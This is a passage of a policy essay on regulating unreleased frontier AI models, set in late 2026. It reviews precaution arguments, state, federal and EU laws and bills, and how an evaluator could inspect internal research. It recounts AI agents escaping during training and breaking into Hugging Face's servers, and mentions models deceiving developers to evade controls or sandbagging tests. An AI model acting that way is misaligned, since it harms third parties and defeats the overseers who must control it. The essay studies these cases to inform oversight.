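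The argument favours delay over a permanent ban, because a ban that is hard to lift also closes off a choice. The argument is weaker if rules tend to last, as Elon Musk told the governors they do, or if a rival uses the delay to take an irreversible step of its own.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has both criticised and defended precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle, which would forbid any activity that might do serious harm, gives no guidance because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, and it forbids both. For example, a regulator who keeps a drug off the market for safety reasons exposes patients to the disease it would have treated.

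He nevertheless defended a narrower principle for catastrophes. When the worst outcome is disastrous and officials cannot assign it a reliable probability, he thought they could reasonably give up more than usual to rule it out. He also thought they should weigh what they would give up and check that the precaution does not create a catastrophic risk of its own. Extinction through AI seems to fit the first part of his principle as well as any risk could. The conditions are harder to meet, because opponents of a slowdown say it would hand the most powerful AI to a dictatorship.

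### Tiny probabilities and dangerous precautions

A common objection to this way of thinking is that a large enough loss can justify anything. Suppose that 10 quadrillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. With L that large, a rule that cut a one-in-a-billion danger by a tenth would save a million expected lives. By the same reasoning, governments should spend heavily on any disaster anyone can describe, however absurd. Philosophers call a case like this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger promises Blaise Pascal an astronomical reward if he hands over his wallet.

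Supporters of regulation can avoid much of this problem by counting only people now alive, as the illustration above does. They can point out that 1 per cent isn't a tiny probability, and that people insure against much less likely things. These replies work if the experts' estimates are at least roughly right. But the chance that one particular law prevents extinction is p × r, not p, and for a narrow reporting duty that product may be very small. Someone who defends such a duty by appealing to trillions of future people is making the mugger's argument again. The duty's other benefits, such as finding security faults, are a better defence.

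The other objection, Sunstein's, is that a precaution may bring dangers of its own, so r in the test can be negative. If careful companies alone halted their work, authoritarian powers could get ahead, as Dario Amodei fears. A rule that delays release could encourage the secret development that Sam Altman warned senators about in 2023. Advanced AI might also help prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic, so a delay would leave people exposed to those for longer.

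If r is negative, a higher p makes the rule worse. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent has an especially strong reason to avoid a rule that moves AI development to a less careful country. High estimates of p therefore can't justify a halt on their own, and two people with the same estimate can reasonably want opposite laws because they disagree about what other companies and countries would do. Opponents who simply point to China also need a reason to think that a particular rule would make China's position much stronger. A duty to secure a test environment, for instance, would hardly do so.

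### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Some researchers want policy to follow evidence rather than guesses. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. Governor Gavin Newsom took a similar position that year when he vetoed California's SB 1047 and asked for risk management "rooted in science and fact". Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep the existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems.

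In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that waiting for evidence can make evidence harder to get. Developers decide what to publish, and after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some effects of AI are also much easier to measure than others, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

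Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' use of scientific doubt to postpone regulation. They point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had commercial ties to AI that the article did not disclose, including a post as Meta's vice-president of AI research. The authors should have disclosed these ties, but the comparison with tobacco is not very strong. By 1965 doctors had years of studies showing that smokers died younger, while nobody has comparable evidence about extinction through AI. It is also easy to pick past warnings that turned out to be true, but companies have asked for more evidence about false alarms too.

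The point about who controls the evidence is much stronger. The incidents of 2026 support it, since the public learned about several of them only because the companies searched their own records. Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals to help governments identify and study the risks, and they think a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt such rules now.

Bommasani and 19 co-authors published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science* later in 2025. Arvind Narayanan was among them, although he and Sayash Kapoor had written that estimating the probability of danger from artificial general intelligence was "not meaningful". Bommasani and colleagues still wanted evidence to guide policy, but they also wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who look for faults. Bommasani's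 and Casper's groups now largely agree on rules of this kind, but Bommasani's group worries more about governments committing themselves to a strict rule on weak evidence, while Casper's worries more that a demand for proof will delay every rule.

### Why gathering evidence needs a lower probability

The test helps to explain why the two groups can agree about evidence-gathering rules while disagreeing about prohibitions. As another example, suppose legislators see a 90 per cent chance that p is 0.01 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent, which gives an average of about 0.5 per cent. Assume also that a five-year halt would remove half the danger, and that AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, so the delay would lead to 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. A halt now would save only about 20 million expected lives, so it fails the test.

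Suppose the legislators could learn which case they were in before deciding. If the danger were tiny, they would let development continue. If it were serious, a halt would save 200 million expected lives and lose 30 million, a net gain of 170 million. The chance that it is serious is one in ten, so the information is worth about 17 million expected lives. They should reject the halt for now but make almost any reasonable sacrifice to get the information in time. Real tests are less reliable, but one that detected the serious case half the time and never raised a false alarm would still be worth about 8.5 million.

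A rule is also easier to justify if it causes little delay. A duty to test models and report the results might delay AI by a week, which would lose about 115,000 lives on the same assumptions. If the duty removed 2 per cent of the danger, because officials sometimes acted on what they learned, it would be expected to save more lives than the delay lost whenever p was above about 0.07 per cent. The five-year halt is justified only if p is above 0.75 per cent, roughly ten times as high.

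This advantage disappears if nobody uses the evidence. If officials filed the reports unread and the duty removed only 0.1 per cent of the danger, p would have to be above 1.4 per cent, about twice the figure for the halt. So a legislature that gathers evidence first should also decide who will read it and what they may do in response. Someone who expects AI's abilities to jump suddenly has less reason to be satisfied with such a rule, because the evidence might come too late to use.

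## Which laws and bills reach a model before release

American laws on advanced AI mostly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but officials can do little to stop a model. Several proposals from late 2026 would give them that power. The table shows where the main laws and proposals stood on 4 December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main targets | What it reaches before release |
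|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Training and internal use |
| EU AI Act | In force; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Development of models that later go on sale; lawyers disagree about purely internal use |
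| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Internal use, through the company's own assessments |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 December | Frontier developers | Internal deployment and the pace of AI research |
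| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | July version in committee; revision announced in November | Developers above 10²⁶ operations that also pass tests of revenue and spending | The decision to use a model internally |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee since July | Companies with $500 million in revenue from a system that cost over $100 million in computing | Little, unless the system is already on offer |
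| California's recommendations | Not yet a bill | Large frontier developers | Internal use, and computing power spent on automated research |
| White House Accord | Signed in September; voluntary | The companies that signed | Internal and outside safety audits |

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Its main duties began before training. The bill required developers to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

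Before releasing the model or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause such harm, and could not release or use it in these ways if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, had similar duties.

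Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. He asked for rules based on science and argued that size is a poor guide to danger. A small specialised model could be as dangerous as a very large one, he said, so a law covering only large models might give the public a false sense of security. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it seems a better reason to add some small models than to leave out the large ones. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. That test is easier to apply in a bank or a hospital than in a laboratory, where the developer may not yet know what the model can do.

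The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. The three it considered most significant, in California, New York and Michigan, would all have required major developers to publish their safety and security protocols.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act has two exclusions for research. The first covers models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or a system is "put into service", but it does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

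Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has duties, which are heavier if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the company must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main pretraining run, so a company that intends to sell a model has to think about its risks well before the launch.

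Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The Act's definition of "put into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. On this reading, a laboratory in Paris that uses an unreleased agent to work on the laboratory's software has left the research phase. But the heaviest duties apply to models on the European market, and the agent's model is not for sale.

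According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that help courts interpret it, a company's own model counts as being on the market if the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. This does not apply to models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

The meaning of "essential" is open to dispute. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 writes code and generates data for the company. If some of that data helped to train a version of Claude sold in Europe, a regulator might call the work essential to a product. Anthropic could answer that it would have found other data, and that work done in San Francisco is not use in the EU. If the companies are right, the Act covers the development of a model they intend to sell but may not cover a more dangerous one they keep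 for internal use.

### The state laws

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the framework must cover risks "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

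The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition covers a model's whole life. However, each company writes its own framework. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, but cannot reject a framework for being too weak. For the smallest company in the top category, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

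The revenue test makes sense for protecting startups, but it fits unreleased research badly. A company that raised several billion dollars, trained an enormous model and sold nothing would still have to report critical incidents under SB 53, but it would not have to publish a framework or send the state its assessments of internal use. SB 1047, which used training cost instead of revenue, would have covered it fully.

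New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The amendment published by the New York State Senate defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way. New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315.

A short reporting deadline helps only if the event meets the law's definition of an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death or injury. An exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore never report a model that escaped but hurt nobody.

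### The three bills to test and block models

Three federal proposals would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). They differ over who tests the models and at what stage.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. The draft would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards before internal or external deployment. A developer would be liable if its model did something unintended to a third party. Maloy described the plan as a check before systems "go into wide use" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan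 AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but it would also require testing before a company uses a model internally.

The draft also addresses recursive self-improvement by giving new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's waiting period would apply automatically to every new frontier model, whereas this power would take effect only if an official chose to use it.

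The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might start work in the summer of 2028. Pachocki thinks AI could be producing rapid improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The licence would give the government strong power over products but, as they describe it, much less say over a model that a company never means to release.

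The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July. It would require a large developer to review its risk assessments before deciding whether to use a model internally. An outside auditor would check each year that the company was following its own framework. The main duties would apply to developers that had, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company that sold nothing would therefore be exempt from them, much as it would be under SB 53.

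Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need an assessment by a licensed verification organisation. The assessor would judge whether the company's precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is close to the expected-value test, but an assessor would have to apply it to a real model. Assessors would propose their own methods, and the department could refuse a licence if the methods were inadequate. Officials could raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so powerful models could gradually fall below it as training methods improved.

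Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use in an emergency, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, adds that the developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day.

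Trahan has since revised the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits concerning recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require a covered company to be able to stop its system, cut off users and shut the system down, and to report a covered incident within 15 days. It would not require anyone to test a model or approve its release.

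After determining that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stand in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

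This is a sensible design for a system with millions of users, where a shutdown might interrupt a hospital or a power company. The bill directs officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and whether users could be moved to an older version. The design is less suited to a model inside a laboratory. Officials could also order a shutdown only after an incident, so they could not use this power to prevent the first one.

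### California's new recommendations

The most ambitious proposals for unreleased models are recommendations that California's Government Operations Agency wrote in autumn 2026 with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes them. He supports them enthusiastically, so his account probably presents them favourably.

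Every large developer would have to meet minimum safety and security standards set by the state. State-licensed evaluators would have continuing access to the company's staff and information, and the state would see their unredacted findings. The company would have to prove that it complied. If it could not, a court could bar it from developing any further models until it did. The state could also order an immediate shutdown if danger was imminent and the company was not already acting.

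Companies would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. If the risk became unacceptable, the state could cap that share. Under a 20 per cent cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use no more than 20,000 for automated research, but it could double that number by doubling its total. The cap would therefore slow automated research less in a company that was growing quickly. The law would also have to define AI research so that a company could not avoid the cap by calling the work something else.

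Newsom supports these recommendations, which go well beyond SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him in January, welcomed the standards, independent checks, incident reports and shutdown power, but did not mention the cap. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The legislature could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. The governor could instead call a special session, in which a law passed by a simple majority would take effect about three months after the session ended.

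### The White House Accord

The federal government's arrangement is an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with Trump in September. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as a set of largely voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors.

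This deadline is earlier than any Congress could realistically impose, and a good auditor might find serious problems. But the deadline is a voluntary promise, so a company could miss it without breaking the law. An auditor also needs access to unreleased models and the freedom to report bad news, and a company that hires its auditor voluntarily can negotiate the terms of both. A coalition letter of 16 September from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) instead asked the Senate for compulsory independent audits, and for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

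### How each would have handled the Hugging Face breach

Suppose that all these laws and proposals had been fully in effect in spring 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that the unreleased model that led the attack exceeded the relevant compute thresholds.

*Before the breach.* SB 1047 would have required security measures, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol before training started. SB 53, which was in force, required a framework that addressed internal use, and New York's law would have required much the same. FRONTIER would have added an outside audit. Under the SAFE AI Act or California's recommendations, officials could have set a binding standard for the test environment itself. MONITOR's licence would not have applied to a model kept in the laboratory. The EU AI Act would probably have excluded such a model too, although OpenAI would have had duties for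 GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model involved.

The test was itself the dangerous activity, so a duty to test a model before deployment would not have been enough. SB 1047 would have let a developer train and evaluate a model before making the full assessment of harm. Under the SAFE AI Act, a company might say that it had not yet deployed a model it was only testing. A duty to secure the test environment would have been the most useful.

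*During the breach.* The agents' activity went unreported for eight weeks, so no official would have known to order a shutdown. The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act and in California might have noticed the activity in May or asked about the outage in early July, but they might also have missed it, as OpenAI's own managers largely did. Even if somebody had alerted the Commerce Secretary, FRONTIER's emergency power would probably not have applied, because it requires an imminent catastrophic risk, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53.

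The definition of an incident mattered much more than the reporting deadline, because only a law that covered the May escapes would have brought OpenAI's disclosure forward much. Some staff already knew about the escapes by 31 May. Under such a law, counting from that date, California's proposed two-day deadline would have required a report by 2 June. Even a 15-day deadline would have required one by 15 June, more than three weeks before the first known break-in.

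On that definition, SB 53 and RAISE do poorly. Loss of control counts under SB 53 only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The deception category might apply, but a lawyer would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased the risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 might have required a report if the escapes demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The EU's duty to report serious incidents would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol at most, and stolen credentials might not have been serious enough.

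FRONTIER's July text counts any loss of control as reportable, even if no one is injured, and California's recommendations would do the same. MONITOR might also require a report, though not through its release licence. The White House Accord would not have required one. The SAFE AI Act would have helped the victims by making OpenAI liable for its agents' unintended actions. According to Wiblin, California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the attacks.

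The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced the bill on 23 July, but the published draft dates from 13 July, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out. Hugging Face had not disclosed the breach by then. The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a structured test. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* concluded that the attack would "probably not" have triggered the shutdown power.

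One could also argue the opposite, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an attack on a stranger's servers is hardly controlled. The May escapes also happened during training, which may not count as testing. Even then, the bill applies only to a company that makes the technology available to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI did not offer Internal Model 1 to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but it came out in 2026, so a court that looked at each model separately would find that it earned nothing in 2025.

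The Secretary could correct part of this, because the bill lets the department update the definitions of covered companies and technology. But it does not let the department update the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to change that. The exclusion has a reasonable purpose, since developers deliberately provoke models into sabotage and deception and should not have to report every success to Homeland Security. But Congress could exclude only behaviour that stays within the test environment. If an agent broke into another company's network during a test, that would then count as an incident.

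### The elections, the veto and state law

The November 2026 elections made federal action more likely, but the president can still block it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

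Those majorities are too small to override a veto by Trump. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A few Republicans already sponsor AI safety bills, but far fewer than that. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so an AI bill would need four Republican senators if every Democrat supported it.

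Trump might not veto every bill, though. He opposes a slowdown, but his administration already has a say in when advanced models come out, and he might accept a law that confirmed this power. Congress could also attach AI rules to legislation he wants, as lawmakers are trying to do with limits on chip exports in the annual defence bill.

Lieu hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in committee. If it fails, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, since House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus. Congress could then correct the definitions.

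The other unsettled question is whether federal law will override state laws, which is called preemption. Congress could set a ceiling, which would stop states from passing stricter rules, or a floor, which would let them. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year ceiling in a draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft's language could displace three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed the preemption clause.

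Opinion in Congress has since moved towards a federal floor that states could exceed. The July version of FRONTIER would still have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws, and neither the SAFE AI Act nor MONITOR would override stronger ones. Lieu has said he would reject a ceiling. But the Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers had still not agreed on this, and companies that operate nationwide have an interest in a single set of rules.

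The choice between a federal ceiling and a federal floor matters particularly for unreleased models, because California's recommendations would regulate internal work more strictly than most of the federal bills. A ceiling in a law that dealt mainly with release could prevent California from capping automated research, while under a floor the state could impose the cap unless a court stopped it. Wiblin expects companies to argue that the state is restricting free speech, regulating beyond its borders or shutting down models without due process.

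## Whether a regulator could define and inspect unreleased research

The stricter bills would require officials to supervise work that companies do in private, on their own machines and under code names. Sceptics object that nobody can regulate what they cannot see. A law would have to define the research it covers before anyone knows what that research will produce, and inspectors would have to find out whether the developer obeyed.

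### What should bring a model under the law

Legislators have mostly chosen from three triggers for regulation: the computation used in training, the developer's spending, and the developer's revenue. The main alternative is to measure what the model can do.

A developer knows how much computation a model will use before training starts, and a run that occupies thousands of chips for months is hard to hide. But a regulator can't tell from the amount of computation what the model is for or how skilfully the developer trained it.

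A spending threshold has similar advantages, but a fixed sum goes out of date faster because chips get cheaper while methods improve. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $100,000 five years later. A company that owns its chips can also dispute how much it spent on using them.

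Revenue is hard to dispute because it appears in a company's accounts, but a rule based on revenue would miss a company that trains an enormous model and sells nothing.

Capability tests measure the danger most directly, but a regulator cannot use them to control the training run that produces the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said of tests on groups of interacting agents that "it's a mess", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests.

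A law might impose duties on a company once its models were improving twice as fast as before. METR tried to measure this speed-up at Anthropic in autumn 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lawyers for the company and the regulator could therefore plausibly disagree about whether it had crossed the legal threshold.

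It therefore seems best to use computation and spending as early triggers, to decide who must register and admit inspectors, and to use test results later, to decide what the company may do with the model. It would also help to cover a developer that meets *any* of the early triggers. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies above both of its thresholds, so a company escapes them if either measure fails to reflect the danger.

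### How a compute threshold erodes

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ training operations to acquire some dangerous ability, and the law applies at that number and above. If better methods make training E times as efficient every year, the same ability would take 10²⁶ ÷ Eᵗ operations after t years.

| Years later | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
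| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

If efficiency improved threefold each year, a developer could produce the same ability after two years with a ninth of the computation. The model would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ but would still be just above the European Union's 10²⁵. With sixfold improvement each year, it would fall below both.

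How long a fixed threshold works depends on the purpose of the law. If legislators want to watch the leading companies, it can work for years, because those companies' largest training runs tend to grow as methods improve. If they want to supervise one ability wherever it appears, such as designing a pathogen, they would have to keep lowering the threshold, as they would under a lasting ban.

A cap on computation might not stop developers from finding better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation behind each. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. A cap would therefore have some effect on the discoveries that need the most computation, but Barnett doubted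 that caps would be enough on their own.

Some gains do not appear in the count. A developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem a thousand times and keeping the best attempt. Both methods use inference compute, the computation needed to run a model. Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for regulation depend on whether companies use this compute to serve customers or to train better models inside the laboratory. In the second case, a large model can write thousands of good solutions for a smaller model to learn from. The smaller model may acquire much of the larger one's skill, even though its own training run was far below the threshold.

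A legislature can close part of this gap. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests also monitoring data, inference compute and new methods. The case for wider monitoring grew stronger in November 2026, when METR said it was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. An official who watched only the size of training runs would have had little reason to notice the acceleration.

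### What developers would report about internal models

California, New York and the European Union already ask for some information about how companies use AI models internally, but they give companies a lot of freedom over what to include. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of what companies should disclose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The disclosures would cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models, even if customers can use the same model.

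On capabilities, a company would report how its internal models differ from the ones it sells, their scores on a few tests of AI research, and the share of its inference compute they use. On use, it would list the tasks it gives the models and how long the models usually run without human direction, from seconds to days. On safeguards, it would describe how it monitors the models and whether it has tried to fool its own monitors. On governance, it would report which uses it forbids, who has access, and what it plans to do if a model behaves alarmingly.

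They ask what proportion of changes to the software that trains frontier models a human expert reviews. This question seems especially useful because the answer is a number, so a company cannot respond with reassurances instead. A fall from 90 per cent to 20 per cent would show that people were losing control of the process.

Charnock and colleagues want a new report after every significant change, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Reporting after each change matters because new models can follow each other quickly. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. A company that reported only every quarter could finish one model and start using it to build another before officials read about either.

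They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 suggests that this is too optimistic. In the public version, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company's central estimate was just below two, and that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement left readers more confident than the company was that the factor was below two, though it was not exactly false. Readers learned of the difference only because METR had read both versions.

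### What embedded evaluators have seen so far

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access close to that of an employee. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company can remove some customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removals. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers see much less and need permission to publish.

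The most informative result so far is METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which comes from a separate project that began before these placements. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data and about 15 interviews. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

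According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR dismissed this as very weak evidence. METR also thought, however, that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

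The public saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public in that project. The October terms are narrower, but nobody yet knows how broadly the company will interpret "architecture". A regulator with a legal right to the full report could still have read all of it, so the redactions do not show that inspection is impossible.

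An evaluator inside a company can question researchers, look at training records and ask why managers ignored a warning, but she cannot read what nobody wrote down. Six people also cannot follow tens of thousands of agents without relying on other AI systems. Evaluators need employees who are willing to talk, too. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A law that gave evaluators access to companies would therefore also need to protect the employees who help them.

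### How to check a cap on automated research

The cap on automated research that California is considering would be difficult to check, because the same chips, and often the same model, can switch between doing research and answering customers. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed several ways to deal with this. They work with the AI Futures Project, spent less than a week on the ideas, and describe them as tentative.

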